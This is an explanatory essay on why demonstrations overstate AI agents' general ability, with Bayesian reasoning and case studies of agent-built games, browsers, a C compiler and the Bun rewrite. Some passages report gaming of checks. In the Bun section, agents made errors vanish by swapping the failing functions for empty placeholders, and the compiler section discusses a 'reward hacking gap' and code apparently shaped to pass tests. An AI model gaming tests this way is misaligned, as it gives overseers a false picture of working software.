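# Why AI agents can look more generally capable than they are: impressive demonstrations and tests that vary the task

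## What a demonstration is evidence of

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. People often judge an agent by a demonstration, which is one or a few results that someone chose to show. Suppose a developer asks an agent to build a two-player card game and posts a video of it. The cards look right, the rules work and the computer opponent plays reasonably well. A viewer who runs a small clinic concludes that the agent can design software, and plans to have it build the clinic's booking system.

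The viewer's conclusion may be right, but it covers a great deal of software that nobody has seen, and the video shows only one game. An agent's reliability is how consistently it succeeds when someone runs the same task again. If the developer asked for the same game ten times, this agent might produce ten working games or only one. A variation is a deliberate change to the task that should not defeat anyone who has the ability in question, such as asking for three players instead of two, or for a rule that reverses the order of play whenever a queen appears. The agent might handle these changes or might produce a broken program. The booking system differs more from the original game. Success there would be transfer, meaning success on tasks that differ from those on which the agent showed its ability or was trained.

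It may also be unclear what "the agent" refers to, because the video shows a model working inside a scaffold (or harness), the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. The same model may do better or worse in a different scaffold. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of whether to blame the model or the scaffold for failures, therefore compares complete pairs of model and scaffold. A clinic that buys access to the model alone does not get the scaffold used in the video.

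### Performance and competence

Inferences like the clinic owner's usually work for people, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks this is why they mislead us about machines. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) distinguishes performance, what a system did on a particular occasion, from competence, the underlying ability to succeed across a range of related tasks. An image-labelling program of the time could correctly report that a photograph showed a baby with a stuffed toy. Brooks pointed out that the same program might also label a grotesque collage of baby parts "baby", a mistake no person would make.

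Two years later, Brooks (2017) explained why people overestimate AI systems in a blog essay that MIT Technology Review also published, as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). People routinely infer a person's wider abilities from one performance. A traveller who gets sensible directions from a stranger will also ask the stranger how to pay on the bus. Someone who can drive a manual car can presumably drive an automatic. A person who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park can surely also describe a Frisbee's shape and say whether a three-month-old could play. People make a mistake when they hear that an AI system has performed a task and assume it can do everything else that a person who performed the task could do. This is a form of human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI.

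One of Brooks's examples involves generalizing from a failure rather than a success. A shopper asks a hardware-store employee for an electrical fitting and ends up among the garden tools. The shopper decides that the employee does not know the store and will not ask them where the bathroom fixtures are. That is a sound judgement about a shop assistant, but the same reasoning leads an observer to underestimate an AI agent by concluding from one strange failure that it has no real ability.

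Brooks (2024) stated the argument as a law in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*: when an AI system performs a task, observers immediately estimate its competence in areas that seem related, and the estimate is usually "wildly overinflated". Brooks also claimed that large language models, which today's agents are built on, cannot reason at all.

Much of what Brooks wrote about the machines is now out of date. In 2017 he wrote that image labellers had "no chance" of answering the Frisbee questions. In November 2026, in *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, more than half of them about images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Brooks's flat denial that machines could reason is also out of date. Kelly and colleagues note that leading models perform at breakthrough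 level in mathematics, programming and science, and are puzzled that the same models still sometimes fail at elementary tasks.

Brooks's point about observers does not depend on any of this. A person's abilities go together for reasons. Someone who recognises a Frisbee, for example, has probably thrown one and knows how wind affects it. A model acquires its abilities differently, so testing is needed to find out which of them go together. The tests may show an uneven ability profile, in which the model is strong at some tasks but weak at others that people find no harder. A system can have a far wider range of abilities than a 2017 image labeller and still have a different mix of abilities from a person. Brooks argued from everyday examples, though, and establishing how strong the observers' habit of generalising is requires experiments on how people judge AI.

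### What it is to be able to do something

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability when, under some suitable set of conditions, it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". On this account, a single successful performance does not amount to a capability.

The word "reliably" in this definition excludes luck, since a program that emits random characters would eventually produce a working card game. The phrase "under some suitable set of conditions" means that failure under a bad set-up doesn't count as inability. Wording, tools and settings all affect what a model produces, and Harding and Sharadin count the scaffold as one of these conditions. Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into prompts, tools and budget to get a system's best performance. When it is poor, a failure may be due more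 to the tester's choices than to the model's limits.

Harding and Sharadin put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not want to credit models with intentions. They mean that the output is best explained as directed at the task, and they propose a behavioural check. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. If a model that answers 57 to "23 + 34" is adding, its answer will change when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when the symbol is replaced with "plus". If it is following an earlier instruction to answer 57 whatever the question, it will still answer 57 after the first change. Changing the numbers can also reveal a memorised answer, because a model that has only stored the solution to one problem cannot solve a similar one.

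The check is easier to interpret for arithmetic problems than for software. Almost any rewording of a request for a card game might reasonably lead to a slightly different game, and people can disagree about which changes should matter. In practice, a tester changes the rules of the game and sees whether the new program follows the new rules.

A buyer may also find the definition too generous. If an agent builds a sound booking system only after an expert has spent a month tuning its instructions, it still counts as having the capability, because some suitable set of conditions exists. The clinic owner wanted to know what would happen with an ordinary request on an ordinary day. Harding and Sharadin answer that a good test resembles the setting in which people will use the model. But under their definition, an agent that can do a task may still fail to do it for the buyer. A demonstration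 by the agent's developer, who is skilled at elicitation, is mainly evidence that the agent can do the task.

Researchers with more practical aims have arrived at similar definitions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), which concerns moving capabilities from one model to another, requires average performance above a threshold over many questions and wordings, and requires it to survive minor changes in both. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items. By the same reasoning, it holds that a single failed item is not enough to diagnose a weakness, because the failure may come from an unlucky run, an ambiguous question or a grading program that misread the answer. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) adopts Harding and Sharadin's account and concludes that an evaluator needs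 a battery of tasks, because a single task can make a narrow trick look like an ability and can also hide a real ability.

### How far one success should move the viewer

A small calculation shows how much the card game should count as evidence. Suppose that before seeing the demonstration, the clinic owner thinks the agent is equally likely to be general or narrow. A general agent succeeds on 90% of tasks of this kind, demonstrated or not. A narrow agent succeeds 90% of the time on the demonstrated card game but only 20% of the time on variations of it, perhaps because its training included many games just like that one.

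Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the owner multiplies the odds that the agent is general rather than narrow by the probability of the evidence if the agent is general, divided by its probability if the agent is narrow. For the displayed game, both probabilities are 0.9, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. However polished the game is, it doesn't help the owner tell whether the agent is general, because a narrow agent was equally likely to produce it.

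The ratio is 0.9 to 0.2, or 4.5, for a variation that the agent passes, and 0.1 to 0.8, or one eighth, for one that it fails. If results on different variations are independent, the ratios multiply.

| What the owner has seen | Odds, general to narrow | Probability that the agent is general |
|---|---|---|
| The displayed game only | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The game and one variation passed | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
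| The game and three variations passed | 91 to 1 | 99% |
| The game and one variation failed | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| The game, one variation failed and three passed | 11 to 1 | 92% |

Dismissing a demonstration as proving nothing is also a mistake. It can show that an agent is able to do the displayed task, even if it leaves the agent's ability to do other things exactly as uncertain as before. Suppose there were a third agent that can hardly program at all and produces a working card game once in a hundred attempts. Either of the other two agents is 90 times more likely to produce the displayed success, so the demonstration nearly rules out the third.

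A single failed variation is evidence that an agent is not general, but it is not proof, because even a general agent fails one variation in ten. In the last row of the table, three later passes more than outweigh the failure.

The figures are invented, and the conclusions depend on them, especially on the 20%. If the developer had only asked for green card backs instead of blue, a narrow agent would pass almost as often as a general one, so a pass would be almost no evidence of generality. A pass is stronger evidence when a narrow agent would probably fail the variation. The variations should also be independent, because three that depend on the same rule are closer to one test than to three. How many variations a tester needs is a question of sample size.

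So far the owner has been treating the video as a typical attempt. Developers, like everyone else, prefer to post their good results. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. A developer who runs such a weak agent 20 times will very likely have a working game to show.

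A success is weaker evidence when it has been selected from many attempts. Suppose the owner is now comparing an agent that builds the card game 90% of the time with one that builds it 10% of the time, again starting from even odds. A success on a single attempt is nine times as likely to come from the better agent, so it raises the probability that the video shows that agent to 90%. If the video shows the best of 20 attempts, the probability rises only to 53%, because the better agent was almost certain to succeed at least once and the worse agent had an 88% chance of doing so. The video looks the same in both cases, so the owner cannot know which calculation applies unless the developer gives the number of attempts.

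Picking the best of 20 attempts can be legitimate. An agent that succeeds one time in ten is useful when failures do little harm and anyone can recognise a success, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. A clinic would find it harder to tell which of 20 booking systems worked properly.

The same arithmetic applies to failures. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has an 88% chance of failing at least once in 20 tries, and people readily share embarrassing failures. Kelly and colleagues began their project by collecting widely shared social-media posts of elementary errors by AI models. They then wrote new questions, kept only those that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong, and required that a failure be shocking. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but it means that their scores measure performance on questions chosen because a model had already failed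 them. Human volunteers, working without tools on the original version of each question, answered correctly 90.8% of the time.

### Three claims in one

When the clinic owner says that the agent can build software, they are combining three claims: that it did this task, that it can do this task reliably, and that it can do similar tasks.

One result is enough to support the claim "it did this", but a person may have helped produce that result. The second of Brooks's laws is that most successful AI deployments have a person somewhere in the loop, whose intelligence "smooths the edges". The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, picks it up when it gets stuck. Some companies have hidden this help. According to Brooks, driverless cars in San Francisco got remote human assistance every couple of minutes. In the card game demonstration, a developer may have restarted the agent twice and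 fixed the shuffle by hand. If so, the video is evidence of what the developer and the agent can do together.

The claim that an agent can do a task reliably needs evidence from repeated runs of that task. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes made-up systems that attempt ten tasks four times each. One solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. Another solves nine tasks at least once but none on all four attempts. The second system can solve a wider range of tasks, but no one could safely hand any of them over to it. A viewer who saw one success from each system could not tell them apart.

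Real agents show a gap of this kind. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their sense of "reliability" is broader than the one used above and includes stability under changed conditions and whether a system's confidence matches its results. They also insist that reliability and capability are separate properties, so a highly capable system can be unreliable and a modest one can be dependable within its limits.

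The claim that an agent "can do things like this" has to be tested on variations of the task, and it is worth much to the clinic only if the agent is also reliable on them. Kelly and colleagues tested both together, using questions grouped into families of four closely related versions. Given four tries at each version, the five best models always get at least one of the sixteen answers right, but their chance of getting all sixteen right averages 85.8%.

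If its errors were purely random, a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time would get sixteen in a row right only 52% to 72% of the time. The five models do considerably better, so their errors must cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Such uneven ability is better for users than scattered errors would be, because people can learn to avoid a known weak spot. But the test only covers models answering single questions without tools. An agent building a booking system takes many steps, and an error at any of them can spoil the rest.

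## Games, comics and software built by agents: what closer inspection found

In 2026, several developers gave agents projects at least as large as a clinic's booking system and published long accounts of what happened. Other programmers then downloaded some of the results and looked for faults. These reports are more informative than videos because they usually describe what help the agent had and what went wrong.

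### Two card games rebuilt as text

In March 2026 Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR (2026), which measures what AI agents can do, was looking for tasks that agents would fail. Jurkovic asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to rebuild basic versions of two commercial card-collecting video games, Slay the Spire and Balatro, that people could play as text in a terminal. Although the model seemed to be the strongest METR had tested so far, Jurkovic expected it to fail, guessing that an experienced engineer would need a few months for the job. It produced rough but mostly playable versions of both games, for about $20 for Slay the Spire and $6 for Balatro.

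Jurkovic's specifications covered much less than the commercial games. The one for Slay the Spire included one of its four characters, and the one for Balatro included one of its fifteen decks. Both left out graphics, saved games and everything players unlock as they progress. The games also suit an agent. Players take turns with no time pressure, most of the information is text, and the rules are exact. Fans have documented those rules in wikis, and the agent had internet access. The original designers had already done the hard work of making the games fun.

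Jurkovic played each version for about two hours, without a fixed scoring scheme. The fights in Slay the Spire felt right, and Jurkovic reached and beat the final boss, using some cheats to get there faster. But the map barely showed which locations connected, many events and some potions were missing, and several items did nothing. In Balatro, most cards seemed to score correctly, including some with complicated conditions that Jurkovic was surprised to see work. Other features were faulty, such as a voucher that should guarantee one card of a certain kind in each pack but instead filled the whole pack with that card. One large gap was a missing reward system, for which Jurkovic took the blame because it wasn't in the specification.

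The faults were not due to a lack of computing budget. Jurkovic had allowed 60 million tokens (the pieces of text that providers use to measure and bill a model's work), and the two runs together used about half.

The Balatro game was the agent's second attempt. Jurkovic found the first game not worth playing because its interface was too awkward, then wrote clearer instructions for the interface and ran the agent again. This is a mild form of selection, since Jurkovic discarded only one attempt and reported it.

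Jurkovic also asked for the complete games, with all their characters and features, which was a natural but harder variation on the task. On the first run of each, the full Slay the Spire had obvious flaws in how the player progresses, and a broken interface made the full Balatro unplayable. One run each is too few to estimate how often the agent would fail, but a reader who saw only the $20 game would probably have expected better.

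In July 2026 Jurkovic re-examined the simplified Slay the Spire and found moderate problems that the first inspection had missed. Most were problems that take a while to surface or that only an experienced player would notice. Jurkovic's general impression is that agents' work often looks good at first and worse with each closer look, whereas first impressions of a person's work are more reliable. Nobody measured this, but it fits Brooks's account of why people misjudge machines, since players who have seen a convincing fight don't think to check the map.

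The case is good evidence that an agent could do weeks of ordinary programming for a few dollars. Jurkovic estimated that reaching the same quality alone would take two to eight weeks, though some colleagues thought it could be quicker. The case is much weaker evidence about inventing games, because the agent was copying existing ones.

### A raccoon game with nothing to copy

In *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave an agent a more open-ended task. In 2022 Willison had used early AI models to produce a description and a fake screenshot of an imaginary game in which a team of raccoons carries out heists. In August 2026 Willison gave both to Claude Fable 5 and, in a single prompt, asked for a 3D browser game that was fun and "a little surprising" and told the agent to make all further design decisions itself.

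The agent could call an image generator to make surfaces for its 3D models. It could also run the game in an automated browser, take screenshots and look at them, which is how it noticed that the raccoon was invisible on narrow screens. It fixed that problem and a button that didn't respond to taps, then reported that the game was built and tested.

Willison found that the game worked, with music, guards carrying flashlights and a dog that tracks the player by scent. "It's not a good game," Willison wrote. It was far too easy, and a player who had collected everything had nothing to do but wait for dawn. The whole idea of the original description was a team of raccoons, but the game had only one playable raccoon and two others that stood motionless beside a dumpster.

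The agent's tests could not have detected this, because they checked that the player could pick up loot, get caught and move on to the next night, and a dull game can pass those tests. Jurkovic's agent did not have this problem, because a faithful copy of Balatro has the same design as the original.

Willison drew the broad conclusion that designing fun games "remains a uniquely human trait". Two days later, Willison gave the same prompt to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and the result was significantly better. The player had to rescue two fellow raccoons from a museum and then stand on them to steal a golden sardine. So the missing team in the first game was a fault of one run by one agent, not a limit on agents in general. Willison didn't say whether the second game was fun, and with only one run each, nobody can tell whether the model, the scaffold or luck made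 the difference.

### Comics and the next panel

A comic's characters have to stay recognizable from panel to panel. One attractive panel is poor evidence that the next will match it.

*The Artificial Cartoonist* (2026) compares a chapter of *Classic Epic*, an AI-illustrated adaptation of the Chinese novel *Journey to the West* from early 2025, with an issue of *The Moon is Following Us*, an American comic drawn by professional artists. Its author, Erik Barkman, teaches graphic storytelling in Denmark and reviews comics for a newspaper.

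The graphic designer Ryan Allen directed every stage of the comic *Classic Epic*. Allen wrote the script, prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion separately for each panel, and arranged the panels into pages. Allen also painted over some images by hand, partly because the hero's facial hair kept changing, so the finished comic looks more consistent than what the generator produced.

On the page that Barkman examined most closely, the Monkey King stands in the middle of every panel, seen from eye level and facing the reader. In three of the five panels, the picture does not match the caption. Where the caption describes him exercising, he holds a rope and smiles peacefully. Where it describes him discussing scripture with schoolmates, he is writing in a book while a single face looks on. One panel resembles a watercolour and the one next to it an ordinary inked comic, as though different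 artists had drawn them, and the Monkey King's face changes width. The professional comic also changes style between panels, but only to mark a flashback, and always in the same way.

Barkman also examined *Captain Coldwar vs. The Nuker*, a four-page comic that ChatGPT-4o's image generator made from a single prompt, with much less human direction than *Classic Epic*. The drawing style was more consistent, perhaps because nobody had requested the panels one at a time. But the story was close to nonsense, and the hero's body and name changed from page to page. He was first Captain Coldwar, then Super-Patriot, then Cosmic Crusader.

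Barkman found similar weaknesses in the three most-liked titles on a website for AI comics, although the most popular one used somewhat more varied viewpoints. These comparisons are limited because Barkman picked *Classic Epic* as representative, knew which comic was which, and compared a relative newcomer's work with that of experienced cartoonists. Barkman acknowledges that the stiff poses and repetitive viewpoints may come from the makers' inexperience, but is much more confident that the software causes the shifting style. A comic by an experienced cartoonist who was also good at prompting could help distinguish the effects of inexperience from those of the software, but Barkman knew of no recent one.

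None of these comics came from an agent that planned its pages, checked them and redrew the bad ones, and no controlled test of agent-made comics seems to exist. Barkman cites a 2025 study by Önal and colleagues in which untrained human artists beat language models at visual storytelling, but it didn't test agents. Willison's agent found its missing raccoon by looking at screenshots, and an agent might catch a changing beard in the same way. Until someone tests this, these comics are evidence only of what people could do with the image generators of early 2025.

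### A browser that did not compile

On 14 January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes software for programming with AI, announced that its agents had spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and had written more than a million lines of code. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by the engineer Wilson Lin, described hundreds of agents working at once, some planning tasks and others carrying them out. Lin included a video of screenshots of the browser and remarked that building one is extremely difficult, even if the result looks simple.

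In an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin described what had helped the agents. The project folder held the official specifications for web pages, and the agents could compare screenshots of their output with a reference image. The programming language, Rust, also helped, because its compiler rejects many kinds of faulty code. The agents had brought in existing libraries for drawing graphics, shaping text and handling part of the page layout, so "from scratch" was not quite accurate. Lin thought they should perhaps have written some of this themselves, but had never told them how much they could borrow.

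Two days after the announcement, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to compile the code (turn it into a program a computer can run) and got 34 errors (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). The programmer then checked the last 100 commits, or saved changes, and could not find one that compiled cleanly. embedding-shapes acknowledged that Lin had never claimed the browser worked, but the screenshots and the talk of progress had given that impression.

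By 19 January the project had build instructions. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reported following them and getting a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge stray plus sign. Willison's own blog was legible, with one quotation mark repeated where it should have appeared once. The glitches reassured Willison that the browser did not merely wrap an existing engine, which would not have made such mistakes.

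Lin's interview helps explain how both reports could be accurate. Lin had let agents save work that contained small errors, because requiring every commit to compile would have made agents wait for one another. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were making thousands of commits an hour. If the last 100 commits came at a similar rate, they covered only a few minutes of work. embedding-shapes was right that Cursor had published no version known to work, but the search covered too little work to support the suspicion that the browser had never compiled.

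In the working version, one of the agents had switched JavaScript off because the part of the browser that runs it was unfinished. Many websites need JavaScript to do anything useful. Wikipedia and CNN loaded slowly but were usable. Lin said that Cursor had built the browser to study how large numbers of agents work together, not for everyday use.

Annoyed by the publicity, embedding-shapes then built a browser too, with a single agent. Willison (2026) describes trying it in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*. The browser took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with roughly 1.6 million lines for Cursor's. It used no outside Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system to handle text and images. It displayed Willison's blog with everything in place except one picture.

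Nobody ran the two browsers through the same set of pages, so the small one may lack much that the large one has. Human involvement also differed, since embedding-shapes steered the agent throughout, while Lin's agents took no instructions once a run had started. Still, the small browser shows that drawing a recognisable web page doesn't require a million lines of code or hundreds of agents. Those figures, the most striking in Cursor's announcement, are therefore weak evidence of how hard the achievement was.

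Shortly before Cursor's announcement, Willison had predicted that someone would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029, and called conformance suites "the cheat code". A conformance suite is a ready-made set of tests that checks whether software follows a published specification. It breaks a large job into many small ones with known answers. An agent can pick a failing test, change the code and rerun the tests to see immediately whether the change helped or broke something else, without a person watching. Web standards and programming languages have such suites because many organisations have to build compatible software. A clinic's booking system has none, so somebody would have to work out what its tests should be.

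### A compiler that passed its tests

The most closely examined software built by agents is probably a compiler for the programming language C. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, which makes Claude, described how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a version of the Linux operating system that started up on three types of processor. It could also compile the database SQLite and the video game Doom, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard compiler test suites Carlini tried.

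The agents had no internet access, but their tests were excellent. Carlini spent most of his effort finding test suites, writing checks around them and adding new ones when the agents made a new kind of mistake. He wrote that these checks had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. The hundreds of separate tests also made the work easy to divide, since each agent could take a different failing test.

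This arrangement failed when the agents tried to compile Linux. Compiling it is a single task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini got round this with GCC, a long-established C compiler. A test program used GCC to compile most of Linux's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler for the rest. If the resulting system worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly. If it failed, the test program switched some of the new compiler's files to GCC and tried again, until it had narrowed down where the fault was. Each agent could then work on a different bug. Few projects can use this method, because it requires a finished and trustworthy program that already does the same job.

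Carlini acknowledged that the compiler relied on GCC for a small part of Linux's start-up code on one type of processor. Its own tools for the last stages of building a program were still buggy, so the demonstration video used GCC's. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all its optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that already worked.

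Within hours of the release, someone complained that the compiler could not handle "hello world", a beginner's program that prints a single line. The complaint drew hundreds of approving reactions and jokes about programmers' jobs being safe. In *Fix #1*, the GitHub user figitaki (2026) traced the failure to where the compiler looked for files. Even a short C program needs some standard files that come with a compiler, and the new compiler used GCC's. The agents had listed only the folders for GCC versions 10 to 14, so the compiler could not find the files on a computer with version 15. figitaki proposed adding the missing folder names, but other users replied that their systems kept the files in still other places.

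The compiler failed on "hello world" because it didn't search for the files it needed, not because it couldn't translate C. It could handle Linux source files that are far more complicated. People took the compiler to be worthless because they see "hello world" as the easiest program, and they assumed, as they would of a human programmer, that failing at something easy meant it couldn't do anything harder. The failure does count against the quality of the engineering, since a careful programmer would have made the compiler search for those files.

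Other testers found more serious faults. In *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent programmer used the new compiler to build SQLite and ran 42 database operations. The answers were all correct, but the operations took 2 hours and 6 minutes, 737 times as long as the 10.3 seconds they took when SQLite was built with unoptimised GCC. Deleting a table took about as long as with GCC, but one query that compared two tables took 158,000 times as long.

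The tester blamed the compiler for keeping values in slow memory instead of the processor's fast registers, and estimated that this and related effects made each step of the query about ten times slower. But that would make the whole query only about ten times slower, however many steps it had. The version compiled with GCC also finished the query in 0.047 seconds, far too fast for the billion steps the tester assumed. The two versions of SQLite were probably not doing the same work, and something other than slow code may have gone wrong.

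The same tester could not reproduce the Linux result. The compiler processed all 2,844 C files without an error, but the final step of joining them together failed with about 40,000 errors. The tester may have used a different compiler version or different Linux settings from Carlini, and also sent some files to GCC through a separate script. The failure therefore doesn't show that Carlini's report was wrong, only that whether the compiler can build Linux depends on the set-up.

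Tests on programs that the agents had never seen are better evidence of competence. John Regehr (2026), a compiler researcher, discussed results from two tools that generate random C programs. The compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from the other. Such errors are especially bad because the compiled program runs but does the wrong thing without warning. Regehr rated the compiler above anything a student would produce for a compiler course but far below compilers for professional use. Still, an agent that had merely fitted its compiler to the test suite would have failed on far more of the random programs.

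*SpecBench* (2026) tests whether coding agents meet a full specification or only the tests they can see. The compiler passed 97.8% of the benchmark's ordinary tests and 83.3% of its held-out ones. Some of the held-out tests contained invalid C, which the compiler accepted when it should have rejected it. *SpecBench* calls the difference between the two scores a "reward hacking gap", meaning that an agent has satisfied its tests without doing the real job. That label seems too strong here. The agents had worked with neither set of tests, and the suite that guided them included no invalid programs, so it never tested the behavior they left out.

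Chris Lattner, who started the LLVM compiler project and now runs an AI software company, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He called the compiler a milestone because the agents had kept a sound overall design across many connected parts. But he saw nothing new in it, and compared it to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. The design closely followed LLVM and GCC, the two major families of open-source compilers, and he believes the model learned from both during training. Some design choices seemed meant to pass tests, and he expected the compiler to do poorly outside its test suite.

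The results on random programs partly support this, although the compiler handled most of the programs. Lattner also concluded that current AI systems in general struggle with this kind of generalisation, but one compiler written by one model is weak evidence for that.

### A rewrite that went into use

Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the language Zig, and memory errors kept causing crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reported that agents had translated all 535,000 lines into Rust in 11 days in May, at a cost of about $165,000. He thought three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and the agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

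The agents had even more help than the ones that built the compiler. The old program defined what the new one should do, line by line. Bun's existing test suite made more than a million checks, and because it was written in a third language, it worked on both versions. Sumner spent three hours preparing a translation guide with the model and tried it on three files before starting on the other 1,400 or so. Up to 64 agents then worked at once. For each piece of code, one agent wrote it and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, without seeing the first agent's reasoning.

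Sumner watched the work closely for most of the 11 days and changed the process when it went wrong. At one stage the agents made errors disappear by replacing the functions that caused them with empty placeholders. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, and the agents stopped doing this within hours. When every test finally passed, Sumner checked by hand that the tests were really running.

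The translation passed the tests, but Sumner later listed 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did). Sumner reported that all of them had since been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction was inside a check that Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of finished programs, so the instruction was left out too. Sumner also counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version had fixed.

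Andrew Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objected to the reliance on tests. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, and the post is openly hostile, but its main argument is good. The old Bun had many bugs that its test suite had missed, so passing the same suite could not show that a million new lines were sound. Kelley also argued that some of the improvements Sumner credited to Rust, such as a smaller program, came from ordinary engineering that the team could have done in Zig. Kelley conceded that Sumner had done something that had seemed beyond the technology.

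Real use partly answers this objection, because it exposes software to situations that nobody thought to test. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, switched to the Rust version of Bun on 17 June. Sumner reported that Claude Code then started 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed a difference. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in the copy of Claude Code on a personal computer and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. By then it had been in use for about a month, mainly in one product, so rarer faults could have remained undetected.

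The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* argues that other companies attempting a similar rewrite would need a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. With those in place, it argues, a rewrite would succeed more often than not. Bun's rewrite is strong evidence that agents can translate a large program whose behaviour is already well defined, but much weaker evidence that they can build a new product, which has no earlier version to match.

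### Success rates and typical cases

None of these reports gives a success rate. Most describe one finished result, and they differ in how much they reveal about the other attempts.

| Result | Attempts behind it | Related attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Slay the Spire | One | One weak run on the full game |
| Simplified Balatro | Two | One unplayable run on the full game |
| Raccoon game | One | A better game from another model |
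| Cursor's browser | Several runs, number not given | A much smaller browser by one person with one agent |
| C compiler | Number not given | Earlier Claude models fell well short |
| Bun in Rust | One, with corrections along the way | None reported |

A single success, even on the first attempt, is not enough to estimate how often an agent would succeed. Building a $20 game ten times would cost only $200, but unfortunately nobody did this. For the largest projects, there may only ever be a single case, since ten repeats of the Bun rewrite would cost $1.65 million.

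It is also hard to know how typical these cases are. Carlini and Sumner work for the company whose model they used, and Cursor sells the kind of tool that built its browser. They published many unflattering details, but a company would have little reason to write about spending $20,000 on a compiler that never worked. The developers also picked tasks that suit agents. Lin chose a browser partly because web standards specify much of it in advance, and Jurkovic listed the features that made the two card games easy to copy.

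In these cases, agents did best when they could check their work against an external standard, such as a test suite or an existing program. The raccoon game had no such check for whether it was fun, and it turned out dull. The pattern is plausible, but these cases can't establish it because they differ in too many other ways. The compiler cost $20,000 and took two weeks of an expert's attention, while Willison ran the raccoon project from a phone with one prompt. Measuring how much the tests helped would require giving the same agent the same project with and without them. Calculating a success rate requires choosing the tasks before seeing any results and counting every attempt. For this reason, systematic reviews of agents' code can be used to estimate how common a fault is, but a single famous project can't.

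## Automatic scores compared with expert review

Jurkovic judged the two rebuilt card games by playing each for about two hours. At that pace, one person would need months to inspect a few hundred results. Researchers who want to score many runs therefore usually rely on automatic tests, short programs that run the software an agent wrote and check whether it does what it should. These tests are easy to repeat and apply the same standard to every agent.

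SWE-bench Verified, long one of the standard benchmarks for coding agents, is a typical example of automatic scoring. It contains 500 problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source projects. The agent receives a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix. After the agent tries to fix the problem, a grading program runs tests written by the people who originally fixed it, and the agent succeeds if its version passes them.

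Such tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to check. They also can't easily assess whether the documentation makes sense or whether another programmer could follow the code, and both matter in a project that other people will have to maintain. A test score may therefore measure something narrower than the ability to do a programmer's job, which researchers would call a problem of construct validity.

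### Working code that was not ready to use

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 began with two results that seemed to conflict. In automatic tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person an hour. Yet in a randomised trial that included many tasks of that length, experienced programmers worked more slowly when they used AI tools. METR suspected that the tests made the model's work look more useful than it was.

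METR took 18 tasks from the trial, 15 from a large JavaScript project called stdlib-js and three from a Python project called Hypothesis. The developers who maintain these projects had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold then attempted the same tasks without seeing the tests. It passed all the tests in 38% of its runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

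METR staff then chose one run at random from each of 15 tasks and examined the code by hand. Four of the 15 changes had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was good enough to merge into the project as it was.

| Fault | Changes that failed the tests | Changes that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
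| Poor or missing documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
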